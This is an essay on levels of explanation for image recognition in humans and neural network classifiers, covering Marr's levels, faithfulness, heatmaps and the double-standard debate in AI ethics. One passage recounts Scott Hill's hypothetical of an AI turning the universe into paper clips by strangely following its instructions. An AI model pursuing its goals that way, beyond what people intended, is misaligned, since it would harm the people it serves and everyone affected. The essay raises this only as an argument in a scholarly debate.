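# Levels of explanation for recognition in people and neural network classifiers

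## What it means to explain a recognition

Recognition means assigning something perceived to a category or identity that the perceiver already knows. A person sees an animal and identifies it as a zebra, or sees a face and identifies it as a neighbour's. This usually happens in a fraction of a second, and people have only limited insight into how they do it. A classifier is a trained model that gives the same kind of answer by calculating a category label for an input, such as a photograph.

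Someone who asks why the answer was "zebra" can get several true replies, which differ in their level of explanation, meaning the vocabulary they use. A symbolic-level explanation uses concepts that people can name and relations between them, such as that the animal is striped and horse-shaped. A perceptual-level explanation uses properties of the image, such as edges, textures, colours or regions, many of which have no name.

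### One photograph, five explanations

Suppose a zebra stands side-on in dry grass, and both a person and a classifier label the photograph "zebra".

The shortest explanation of a recognition draws on category knowledge, for example that a zebra is a striped wild horse and this animal is one. Stevan Harnad used the zebra example in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), a paper on how words come to be connected to things. He wrote the category as a formula, "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes", and pointed out that someone who had never seen a zebra, but could already identify horses and stripes, could in principle use it to recognise one at first sight. In Harnad's account, the ability to identify horses and stripes rests on sensory representations that no formula supplies.

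A longer explanation lists parts and attributes, such as black and white stripes, an upright mane, hooves and a long muzzle. The listener can check each item against the photograph and object if one is missing. The list should depend on what else the listener thought the picture might show. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) gives the example of a system that labels a picture "indigo bunting". Pointing to the colour blue satisfies someone who expected a chickadee, but someone who wondered about a pair of denim trousers needs to hear about wings and a beak. Likewise, stripes explain why the animal is a zebra and not a horse, but they don't help someone who was thinking of a tiger.

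The level below named attributes consists of image features that ordinary language has no words for. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes "high-low frequency detectors" in the image classifier InceptionV1. These have a high output where fine detail on one side of a small region meets a smooth area on the other, as when a sharply focused animal stands against a blurred background. The researchers had not expected this feature and had to invent a name for it. A listener who knows about it can guess the effect of blurring the animal's flank or sharpening the grass, changes that a list of animal parts does not cover.

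One can also describe the activity of units. A unit is one artificial neuron or channel in the network, and its output for a given input is its activation. "These forty units had high activations" is useless to most people, but an engineer with access to the network can look up the same units for other photographs, or switch them off and see what happens to the label. A unit may not have one clear meaning, though. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that has high activations for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They usually find single units the most helpful to discuss, but in cases like this one a direction, meaning a weighted combination of units treated as a single quantity, can be more useful.

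The last level is the weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit's output affects the units after it. With a full list of the weights and the network's wiring plan, a listener could recompute the label exactly for this photograph or any other, but would learn nothing about zebras from the list. The equivalent for a human viewer would be a list of nerve cells and their connection strengths, which nobody can write out for a whole act of recognition.

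### How an image classifier reaches a label

A classifier starts from numbers. *Evaluating Deep Learning and Traditional Approaches Used in Source Camera Identification* (2025) uses a small network of typical construction to identify which device took a picture. The network takes images of 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values per pixel, each between 0 and 1, for a total of 49,152 numbers per photograph.

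The numbers pass through a series of layers. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights called a kernel slides across the image, and at each position the layer multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the results. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) gives the operation in simplified form as

$$Z(u,v) = \sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} K(c,i,j)\,X(c,u+i,v+j) + b$$

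where *X* is the input, *K* the kernel, *b* a constant, *c* runs over the input channels (the three colours, in the first layer), and *i* and *j* run over the rows and columns of the kernel. It looks worse than it is. Imagine a grey photograph and a 3 by 3 kernel whose columns hold −1, 0 and +1. Where a dark stripe (0.1) on the left gives way to a white one (0.9) on the right, each row contributes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the total is 2.4. On an evenly lit patch of sky the total is 0. Where white gives way to dark it is −2.4, and the next step, known as ReLU, replaces every negative number with 0. This kernel therefore picks out dark-to-light vertical edges and ignores the rest. A pooling step then shrinks the result, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, and the next layer repeats the procedure on what remains.

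*Visual Categorization Across Minds and Models* (2025) gives the standard account of what stacking layers achieves. Early layers detect edges and corners, middle layers detect textures and parts such as eyes or fur, and deep layers combine these into whole objects. The evidence is strongest for the earliest layers. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* reports that the first convolutional layer consisted mostly of colour-contrast detectors and edge-like filters in every vision model the team had looked at. Researchers disagree about later layers. Olah and colleagues believe that most units are understandable, but acknowledge that many researchers doubt it.

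The last layer produces one raw score *z* for each possible label. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three labels and scores of 5 for "zebra", 3 for "horse" and 1 for "tiger", the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the classifier returns "zebra".

The weights come from training on labelled examples. For each photograph, the training program computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the animal above is a zebra, the loss is about 0.14; if it is a horse, the loss is 2.14. The program then repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. Even the small camera network has more than six million weights, going by its layer sizes. The training data contain photographs and labels, but nobody supplies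 the concept "striped", so researchers have to find out afterwards whether anything inside the network corresponds to stripes.

### Marr's three levels

"Level" has another established meaning in the study of vision, which is easily confused with the choice of vocabulary. In his book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires three levels. The level of computational theory covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The level of representation and algorithm covers the form in which the device holds its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to get from input to output. The level of hardware implementation covers how the device physically carries this out.

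Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. It adds because of how people expect prices to combine. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are sorted into two piles, and returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. These conditions define addition mathematically. How the register adds is a separate question. It may use decimal numerals, adding from the right and carrying, or it may use binary, where thirty-seven is 100101. A child with a pencil can follow the same carrying procedure as the register's transistors.

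Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, so some phenomena could be explained at just one or two of them. An afterimage is explained mainly by physical mechanism. But few people would accept an explanation of the Necker cube, a line drawing that flips between two apparent depths, if it left out the two three-dimensional interpretations.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, urge researchers who study artificial networks to state which of Marr's levels a claim belongs to. That a language model can complete sentences grammatically is a computational claim. That it first finds the subject, then works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and then fits the verb to it is an algorithmic one. That a particular set of neurons encodes the subject's number concerns implementation. (A purist might reply that artificial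 neurons are part of a program and that the hardware is the chip.)

Explanations in concept words and in perceptual words can both belong to Marr's middle level, the algorithm. Imagine two zebra recognisers. One scores the photograph for "striped" and for "horse-shaped" and returns "zebra" when both scores are high. The other adds up ten thousand unnamed measurements of contrast and texture and returns "zebra" when the total passes a threshold. If the two agree on every photograph, they compute the same thing and could run on the same chip, but they use different algorithms, one operating on named concepts and the other on unnamed features.

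Perceptual vocabulary can also serve at the top level. Marr praised a theory of colour vision for asking how to separate changes in a surface's reflectance from changes in the lighting, which states a computational problem without mentioning objects. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues similarly that a system of symbols may correctly describe the conceptual problem people solve, while the mechanisms that solve it are closer to a neural network and only approximate the symbols. "Striped and horse-shaped" could then correctly describe what the task requires but not the steps that anyone's visual system takes. The choice of vocabulary is closer to cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's contrast between a conceptual and a subconceptual level than to Marr's levels.

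### Faithfulness and intelligibility

An explanation can be unfaithful, unintelligible, or both. Faithfulness is the degree to which it describes what produced the answer. Intelligibility is the degree to which its audience can understand and use it. Weld and Bansal propose testing intelligibility by whether a person can predict how changing a feature will change the output. The complete list of a classifier's weights is as faithful as an explanation can be, but almost nobody could use it. A child can understand "a striped wild horse", but somebody would have to investigate a given classifier to find out how faithful that explanation is.

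In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. In three hand-picked pictures, the concept "striped" contributed more to the zebra score the closer the camera was to the animal, and "horse" contributed less. Three pictures are only an illustration, but they suggest that even a broadly correct formula may fit some photographs better than others.

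Weld and Bansal think that faithfulness and intelligibility almost always conflict in large networks, because a full trace is too complex to follow and any simplification leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, conclude from much the same point that faithfulness has to be a matter of degree, since every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard. They also distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Plausibility also differs from intelligibility. For example, "The classifier returned 'zebra' because of the dry grass" is easy to understand but sounds like a poor reason, even though it may be true.

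A heatmap is a picture marking the regions of an input that most affected the classifier's answer. One common method, integrated gradients, starts from a blank image, often plain black, and fades in a photograph of a zebra in small steps. At each step it measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the zebra score. It then averages these measurements for each pixel and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change from blank to photograph. The resulting values add up to the difference in score between the two images, but they depend on which blank image one chooses, as Schrouff and colleagues note. The heatmap also shows where the evidence was without showing what it was. A bright patch on the flank could be due to the stripes, the contrast or the curve of the belly.

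Some evaluations compare heatmaps with human judgement. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) counts a heatmap for pneumonia as plausible if it highlights the parts of the lung where a radiologist would expect to see the disease. This measures agreement with the radiologist, but the classifier may have used something else. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) measured plausibility and faithfulness, which it calls fidelity, separately in image models and found that gains in plausibility did not guarantee gains in fidelity. More direct tests change the input or the network. Researchers can erase the regions that a heatmap marks as important and see whether the label changes. They can also replace the network's weights with random ones and see whether the explanation changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier work for the point that a method whose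 output stays the same under this test explains nothing about the model.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of language models, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier warned against judging faithfulness by how well users perform with an explanation. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights help users do better at their task but have nothing to do with how the model works. This warning applies less to the newer test, in which observers predict the model's own answer to an altered question.

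### Explaining and justifying

Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision came about. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) built a system to produce such justifications for photographs of 200 bird species. For a western grebe, the system produces sentences about the bird's red eye and long white neck. A sentence about the high activation of a certain filter would explain how the network reached its output, but the researchers thought the bird's visible features would be more useful to people who know little about computer vision.

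The researchers trained the sentence generator to reproduce people's descriptions of the photographs, and rewarded it when a separate text classifier could tell the species from the sentence alone. The generator receives the image classifier's internal features and predicted label, but neither part of the training checks the sentence against how the image classifier reached that label. The sentences are therefore limited evidence of why the image classifier chose a particular species.

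A reason can justify a label without explaining why a classifier produced it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) reports "horse" predictions that rested on hurdles, the jumps that appear in many photographs of horses. Such a classifier correctly labels a picture of a horse clearing a fence. The animal's mane, hooves and long head are good reasons to call it a horse, but they don't explain the classifier's answer. Someone who believed they did would expect the classifier to do equally well with a horse in an empty field.

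### Three questions

The first question is whether people should explain recognition in terms of concepts or lower-level perception. Answering it requires both experiments on which image features people and networks rely on and philosophical argument, because the answer depends partly on what explanations are for.

Experiments are needed to find out how people explain what they recognise. An answer such as "because of the stripes" shows only what a person says when asked. To learn whether the stripes mattered to the recognition, an experimenter has to change them and see whether recognition changes.

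It is also an open question whether anyone can extract explanations in terms of concepts from a trained network, and a network's good performance does not settle it. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used several networks to predict people's judgements of how authentic images were. The predictions were good, but the heatmaps did not identify the cues behind the human judgements. Measurements inside a network provide more evidence. They can establish co-activation, meaning that some part of the network is active when a concept is present in the input. But a unit could be active for every striped thing and make no difference to the zebra score, so finding its functional role, the difference it makes to the answer, requires changing or removing it. Rules extracted from a network need to be compared with the network's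 own outputs, including on photographs not used to extract them. A classifier built to decide through named concepts needs a check that its "striped" score tracks stripes. Whether any of these explanations is intelligible depends on its audience, so finding out takes studies with users.

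## Philosophical arguments over the right level

The philosophical literature contains two disputes about levels that are easy to confuse. The first is about whether the process of recognizing a zebra operates on concepts such as "striped" or on something finer-grained that has no name. The second is about what an explanation should give the person who receives it. Settling one does not settle the other. A forecaster can usefully say that a cold front brought the rain, even though no single air molecule has the properties of a cold front. Similarly, "because it has stripes" might be a useful explanation even if nothing in the viewer's visual system processes stripes as such.

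### Does recognition run on concepts?

Paul Smolensky made the best-known case for the finer level of explanation in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988). Connectionism models the mind with networks of simple units. Smolensky accepted that people sometimes follow explicit rules step by step, as a beginner follows a recipe, but he attributed perception and practised skill to an "intuitive processor" that works below the level of concepts. In such a system, a concept like "striped" is a pattern of activity across many units, each of which also takes part in other patterns.

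Smolensky thought descriptions in terms of concepts were useful approximations. He compared them to Newton's mechanics, which gives nearly correct answers about large objects although quantum mechanics governs their parts. One of his examples was a network that answered questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the current when a resistance goes up. Given a well-posed question and plenty of time, the network gave answers that agreed with Ohm's law, though it did not apply the law as a rule. Given too little time or an inconsistent question, its answers no longer agreed with the law. If human recognition is like this, the description "striped and horse-shaped" should predict a viewer's answers well for a zebra in full daylight, and less well for half a zebra glimpsed at dusk.

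In the same year the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn defended symbols. Their argument, as recounted in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, starts from the observation that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". One would expect this regularity if thoughts had parts that could trade places, like words in a sentence. A symbol system is built from such parts, but a network might learn to handle one of the sentences and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network without this regularity is a poor model of the mind. They held that a network with the regularity has it because it implements a symbol system. In that case, they thought, studying the network helps explain the machinery that thinking runs on, but the account of thinking itself is still symbolic.

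This argument for symbols is strongest when a person recognises something from a description, and much weaker when the thing is familiar. Harnad's novice, who identifies a first zebra from knowing about horses and stripes, has to combine two concepts in a new way, and the same ability should let the novice pick out a spotted horse or a striped dog. Someone who has seen a thousand zebras no longer needs to combine concepts and could go straight from the image to the label.

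By 2025 the regularity that Fodor and Pylyshyn relied on no longer separated people from networks so clearly. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* reports that about 67% of the sentences written by GPT-2, an early and now very weak language model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Image generators can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, although they sometimes attach a property to the wrong object. People are not perfectly systematic either. Like language models, they let their knowledge of the world interfere when they judge whether an argument is logically valid.

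The paper also describes meta-learning, in which a network trains on a long series of small tasks, each teaching it a new visual category from a few examples. If shape defines the category in every task, the network should learn to expect shape to define the next one too, and the same goes for colour. From the outside, such an expectation looks like a rule about categories, and researchers used to think that a learner needed built-in symbols to have it.

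The paper claims only that behaviour once taken as evidence for symbols in the mind's algorithm no longer counts as evidence, because networks produce it too. This does not rule out symbols. Defenders of symbols need new evidence, or need to find out whether networks themselves produce the behaviour by implementing symbols. According to the paper, the truth probably lies between full implementation and no symbols at all. In one of its examples, a group of components in a language model works together to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The components find the name that occurs twice, suppress it and copy the other one, which is close to following a rule. But small changes in the sentence's grammar can break the mechanism. This roughly fits Smolensky's view, on which one would expect the rule to be approximate and to fail in unusual cases.

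The paper still describes the problem itself in symbols, partly because language models learn from text, computer code and mathematics, all of which symbolic systems generated. That reason applies only partly to an image classifier. Its labels come from a human system of categories, but its photographs come from light falling on animals and grass, and the easiest way to match photographs to labels may not involve the concept "striped".

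### The double-standard argument

The second dispute is over what an explanation should give its audience. It grew out of worries about software that helps to decide on bail, insurance or medical treatment. A committee of the British House of Lords had concluded that nobody should deploy an AI system that substantially affects a person's life unless it could generate a full explanation of its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, objected that nobody requires human officials to explain their decisions fully.

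Their argument relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to the material it is made of. From the design stance, one ignores the material and reasons from how the parts work together, as shown, for example, in a diagram of a chainsaw. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it ought to do, given its beliefs and goals. Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. An opponent can list the twenty or thirty legal moves, rank them by how well they serve the goal of winning, and expect the computer to choose one near the top. Predicting the same move from the program's code would take far longer.

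With this in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. People justify their decisions from the intentional stance. A judge cites beliefs about the offender and the aims of the sentence, and does not describe brain activity.
2. Such reasons leave out the mental processes behind the decision and sometimes misreport them, because hunches and biases work out of their owner's sight.
3. Courts, employers and the public accept these reasons anyway, and for most practical purposes they are right to do so.
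4. A machine that takes over a decision of this sort does the same job, so it should meet the same standard unless some relevant difference calls for another.
5. Machines can meet that standard. Software can report which factors counted most in a decision, or which changes would have reversed it.
6. Explanations in terms of reasons are therefore enough for machines too, and regulators should not treat access to a machine's inner workings as the ideal.

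In an example of step 5, a car insurer tells a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. She can understand, check and act on this, and a printout of the model's weights would add nothing she could use.

Most of the disagreement is about step 4. Zerilli and colleagues considered the suggestion that one algorithm can affect millions of people, and answered that a supreme court or a head of government can too. High stakes call for closer scrutiny whoever decides. They made an exception for AI that became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Stricter rules for AI would then probably be justified, since those benefits would be the reason for using it. This exception leaves more room for unequal standards as the systems improve.

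Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, later set out what makes such an explanation good enough. It must be short enough for its audience to grasp and must predict what the system will do with other inputs. He asked only that it predict as well as people's explanations of their own decisions do, which may not be very well. He also applied the idea to image recognition. Earlier researchers had trained a network to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which the wolves generally had snow behind them. They then used LIME, a method that alters an input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. LIME indicated that the network was relying on the snow.

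Zerilli restates this as reasoning: the network believes that snow indicates a wolf, this picture has snow in it, so the network concludes that the animal is a wolf. Anyone who knows what wolves are can see that this is a bad reason, without knowing anything about the network's layers. The example is persuasive but easy, because snow has a name and fills half the picture. A network that relied on some property of fur texture that has no name would be harder to describe in a sentence beginning "the network believes that".

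### Faults in the design, and people who keep their word

Critics of the double-standard argument point out that some faults show only at the design level. In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A flight-control program had pushed the plane's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. From the intentional stance, the program believed the nose was too high and sensibly lowered it. Someone had to look at how the program was built to discover that it relied on a single sensor and that a safer design was available.

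People also switch to the design stance when human perception fails. If a man regularly confuses red and green, his optician explains this by the light-sensitive cells in his eyes, not by his reasons. But an optician can seldom trace the whole process from eye to answer, whereas engineers can inspect and change any part of a network. The critics conclude that this greater control gives engineers more responsibility, so it is fair to ask more of them.

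They also doubt that the intentional stance always works for networks, even ones that function as intended. A dog classifier's answer might depend mainly on one pixel's value raised to the seventh power, divided by the cube of another and multiplied by a third. The classifier could be very accurate even though this quantity corresponds to no belief about dogs. Saying that it "believes" the animal is a dog would add nothing to the label. Dennett's test was whether talk of beliefs helps to predict behaviour, and here it might not. Only measurement can show whether real classifiers are like this.

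Zerilli accepts much of this. He agrees that engineers need design-level explanations to prevent malfunctions, and that a reasons-style explanation fails if it does not predict. He adds that a reasons-style explanation is of little use when it cites a correlation nobody can interpret. One medical model associated asthma with a better chance of recovering from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. Until somebody worked that out, the model's "reason" was of little use. His claim covers only people who want to judge whether a particular decision was justified.

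Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, raises a different objection, based on what people do after giving a reason. He accepts that human self-explanations are often inaccurate when given, but argues that they tend to become more accurate afterwards, because people expect complaints if they act inconsistently and so bring their later decisions into line with their stated reasons. For example, a manager who says she turned down an applicant for lack of experience can expect complaints if she then hires someone equally inexperienced. Peters cites experiments in which some participants who had defended a choice they never made stuck to it when asked again.

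A separate program that explains a classifier models the classifier's outputs without changing how the classifier works. Peters imagines a system for predicting reoffending that relies on ethnicity, and an explainer that reports age because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices, whereas a human official who sincerely said "age" might go by age from then on. Peters therefore considers it risky for machines to explain decisions by giving reasons, since listeners are used to speakers who feel bound by what they have said.

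The evidence on how well people keep to their reasons is too weak to support Peters's argument. He infers that they do so partly because accusations of inconsistency are fairly rare, but these could also be rare because hardly anybody keeps track. He knew of no study that had compared how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. His contrast between people and machines also fits some machines better than others. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers uses that text as input to the answer, so the text can affect the answer, although this alone doesn't make it an accurate account of how the model reached the answer.

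Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI may be as transparent as people but denies that this makes the two equally acceptable. He thinks their hidden processes matter. Those behind human decisions evolved slowly, are much the same in everyone and are familiar to people, whereas AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue whatever goals their makers set. Hill borrows an extreme example from writers who fear that AI could destroy humanity. No human official, however biased, will decide to turn the universe into paper clips, he argues, but an AI might, as a strange way of following its instructions. A less extreme worry of his is that AI will invent forms of discrimination that nobody knows to look for.

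Something similar can happen in recognition. Few people would take a hurdle as a sign that the animal in a photograph is a horse, but the classifier described earlier did. Someone told that another person saw a horse can assume a good deal about how that person's eyes work, but much less about how a classifier works. Even so, an explanation in everyday concepts, "because of the hurdles", exposes the fault without going down to units and weights. Hill's argument supports closer scrutiny of machines but doesn't settle which level to examine.

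### Who is asking, and why

There may be no single right level of explanation, because different people need to know different things about the same system. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, argues that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person, who lacks the knowledge needed to explain what it does. In his example of software that assesses loan applications, the clerk who types in the data has to know the format for dates of birth. The manager who makes the decision has to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk. An inspector needs to find out whether the software associates a foreign birthplace with risk, and the engineer who must then correct the software needs to know about its internal variables.

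Zednik sorts such needs into four questions, which he takes from Marr's levels. In a wildlife survey that counts zebras from automatic photographs, they might go like this:

| Question | Who mostly asks it | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the classifier do? | The assistant who loads the photographs | It turns a photograph into a species label, and the pixels on the animal's flank affect the label most |
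| Why does it do that? | The ecologist who relies on the counts, or someone auditing them | Its "zebra" label follows striped coats, or perhaps the dry grass that zebras often stand in |
| How does it do that? | The engineer who has to improve it | Certain units have high activations for stripes, and switching them off lowers the zebra score |
| Where does it happen? | The engineer who chooses or repairs the equipment | On a chip inside the camera |

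(The zebras, who in Zednik's scheme would be the "decision-subjects", are unlikely to ask.)

His treatment of "why" is the least obvious part. He thinks that answering it means looking at the features of the world that the system's inputs and outputs correspond to, not inside the system. His example is an old and probably invented story about a network that was trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy ones under cloud, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. A description of which label it gave to each picture would have looked fine. Only comparing the labels with the scenes shows that the labels had nothing to do with tanks.

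A heatmap can sometimes help with this. Zednik describes heatmaps for a network that reads handwritten digits, in which the highlighted pixels form a recognisable 2. He points out that this works only if people can recognise what the highlighted region looks like, and that networks often pick up patterns that people can't recognise. Simplified models such as those LIME produces can help in those cases, but they may misrepresent the system.

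Zednik replies briefly to Zerilli and colleagues in a footnote, saying that those who play down opacity have overlooked how many different people deal with a system and how different their reasons are for wanting to understand it. This seems fair, and Zerilli partly accepts the point when he later restricts himself to people judging a decision. Zednik's framework still leaves the problem that the person asking may choose a vocabulary in which no true answer is available. Suppose the ecologist wants to hear about coats and manes, but the classifier adds up ten thousand unnamed contrasts. The engineer could offer an approximation in the ecologist's terms or an accurate account in others, but knowing who asked would not make the approximation accurate.

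### Doubts about explaining perception in concepts

Some researchers think recognition is a bad place to look for such explanations. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told WIRED in 2018 that it would be a disaster if regulators required an explanation of how an AI system works. He said that people cannot explain how they do most things, and that they make up a story if pressed. His example was a network that decides whether an image contains a pedestrian. If there were simple rules for that, he argued, programmers would have solved the problem long before. He preferred to regulate such systems by how well they perform.

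Zerilli reports a related suggestion Marr made in 1977, that some abilities depend on a large number of simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". If recognising a pedestrian is one of these, any accurate general account of it will be about as complicated as the process. This is an argument against short rules that cover every picture. But just as "he slipped on the ice" explains a fall without a general theory of walking, a short local account may still explain how one picture was classified, as in the wolf and husky case.

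Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues argue in *Explaining Explaining* that only some abilities need explaining. They see no point in asking a robot exactly how it keeps its balance on uneven ground or recognizes speech. Their own robot design has two layers. One learns from data and handles movement and the recognition of sensor input. The other uses explicit knowledge to interpret the first layer's output, reason and plan. In their demonstration, a simulated drone and a ground vehicle search an apartment for a man's lost keys, while on-screen panels show what each robot has concluded and plans to do next. When the vehicle finds the keys, it tells the drone they are north of the couch but tells the man they are behind it, because most people describe places that way.

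Nirenburg and colleagues do not require systems to explain what they call uninterpreted perception, but do want them to explain how they interpret what they perceive. It is hard to say which side of this line recognising a zebra falls on. "Zebra" is already an interpretation of some patches of light and dark, yet people reach it as quickly and easily as they recognise a spoken word. They class the analysis of X-rays as a cognitive ability and not a physical one, although a practised radiologist may also see some abnormalities at a glance. If the boundary depends on how much thinking a task takes, it will move as people get better at the task.

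In *Bigger than a Blackbox*, a post on the website of the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Robin Hill calls the search for meaningful nodes inside neural networks "misguided". She considers a network that recognises dogs. Researchers are puzzled when its nodes do not correspond to a wet nose, ears or fur, and she asks why the nodes should. People may not use those features either, even if they mention them. They may instead recognise a dog by its gait, the tilt of its head or the shape of its muzzle. Even if people do use the features they name, a system with a different make-up has no obvious reason to divide up dogs in the same way. Physicians once sorted human personalities by blood, phlegm and two kinds of bile, and nobody would expect to find nodes for those.

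Her argument is a good reason not to assume that a network contains our concepts, but it doesn't show that looking for them is misguided. Researchers can check whether a unit's activation rises and falls with the presence of a dog's nose, and a surprising negative result would be as informative as a positive one. Olah and colleagues, for example, found both familiar features and unexpected ones. Hill also remarks that nobody should be surprised when the word vectors for "king", "male" and "female" combine to give something close to "queen", because the data came from people. People also supply the labels on a classifier's training photographs, and a network that has to separate zebras from horses is under some pressure to register stripes, whether or not it shares anything else with us.

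The same website has also published the opposite view. In Communications of the ACM's *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, the AI researcher Walid Saba compares two imaginary robots that work out 3 × (5 + 2). One has explicit definitions of addition and multiplication. The other has learned from many examples and looks for something similar to what it has met before. Saba argues that only the first understands what it is doing, so only it can explain its answer and handle any new calculation. In his view, explanation requires manipulating symbols, and networks break their inputs into "microfeatures" that mean nothing to anyone.

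Saba also predicted that networks would never manage planning or high-level reasoning, and cited failures by language models of 2024 as evidence. Later models have succeeded where those failed. Their success breaks the link he drew from understanding to explanation to generalisation, though it does not by itself refute his claim about explanation, since a system might reason well and still be unexplainable. Human recognition was already a problem for his argument, because people recognise zebras they have never seen before, from new angles and in bad light, and cannot say how. Saba makes an exception for image recognition, granting that learning from data may be the only suitable method for it. He would make it one module in a larger system that reasons with symbols. On this point, he and Nirenburg and colleagues are not far from Hinton.

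### From loans to zebras

Nearly all the double-standard literature is about decisions such as loans, parole and hiring. A loan officer weighs considerations, has aims and could have decided otherwise, whereas a person who sees a zebra can cite evidence but did not deliberate or choose what to see. Zerilli and colleagues distinguish practical reasoning, which justifies actions, from reasoning that justifies beliefs. They argue only about practical reasoning, but recognising a zebra means forming a belief.

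This weakens step 1. Someone who says "because it has stripes" is describing the animal. The statement gives the listener a reason to agree that they can check by looking, and it need not report any belief or goal that led the speaker to the answer. A classifier's explanation could be a good justification in the same sense, and that may be enough for a visitor who wants to learn what zebras look like. It would not be enough for the ecologist, who needs to know whether the classifier will recognize zebras standing on bare earth.

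Step 4 changes as well. A rejected applicant has a claim to reasons because the decision affects her and she may want to contest it. Usually nobody has such a claim when a passer-by calls an animal a zebra. When recognition has serious consequences, a decision normally follows it. For example, a doctor sees a shadow on an X-ray, takes it for pneumonia and then chooses a treatment. The doctor can choose the treatment by the sort of reasoning that the double-standard argument describes, but the recognition may not involve such reasoning. An explanation that doesn't separate the two could therefore wrongly suggest that the doctor deliberated over what the shadow was.

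Some replies to the argument apply to recognition better than others. The point about design faults still holds, since a dirty lens or an overused cue can spoil recognition as easily as a bad sensor can bring down an aircraft. Scott Hill's point is arguably stronger here, because people's eyes and visual systems are more alike than their opinions about creditworthiness. Experiments are needed to determine how far people's errors on pictures differ from those of networks.

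Peters's argument loses the most force when applied to recognition. A manager who cites lack of experience can apply that standard to the next applicant. Someone who identifies a zebra "because of the stripes" has not promised to call every striped animal a zebra, and could not stop seeing a faintly striped zebra as a zebra just to be consistent. Over time, though, stated reasons can shape what a person sees. Peters notes that skills learned as deliberate steps often become automatic with practice, so experts may forget the reasons they once learned. A birdwatcher who began by checking wing bars against a field guide may now simply see the species. If asked how she recognises it, she will probably mention the wing bars, but she can't easily tell whether she is describing how she learned, how she now recognises the bird, or both.

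## Experiments on how people explain what they recognise

We can ask whether a birdwatcher's reason helps someone else identify the bird, and also whether it was really her reason. Psychologists have tested both, though seldom in the same experiment. Some have collected people's explanations of pictures and measured how much the explanations help other people. Others have controlled what influences a person's answer and compared those influences with the reasons the person gives.

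### Explaining a zebra to a small child

Few researchers have studied how people explain pictures, perhaps because people can name what they see without explaining it. *Individual differences in explanation strategies for image classification* (Qi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports one such experiment, with 62 participants. The 160 photographs covered 20 classes, nine of them natural (including zebras, horses and lemons) and eleven manufactured (such as brooms, harps and sofas). Participants saw each photograph with its correct label and typed a reason for the label while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They wrote in English, although only seven were native speakers.

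The researchers told participants to imagine explaining to someone who knew nothing about the categories, such as a very young child. In a second paper on the same experiment, *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give the example answer that participants saw first. Its explanation of a picture of an elephant included "a long trunk below the eye next to a white pointy object". Participants who wrote too little about the image got a reminder of this example. The experiment therefore shows what people write when they try to describe an image to a beginner. They might have given another adult a shorter answer.

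Qi and colleagues scored the wording in two ways. To measure how visual it was, they averaged published ratings of how strongly people experience each word's meaning through sight across the text. "Black white stripes" scores high. To measure how conceptual it was, they used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree of kinds, and calculated how few steps separate each noun from the label. For the label "zebra", "horse" is close because both are kinds of equine, but "stripe" is far away.

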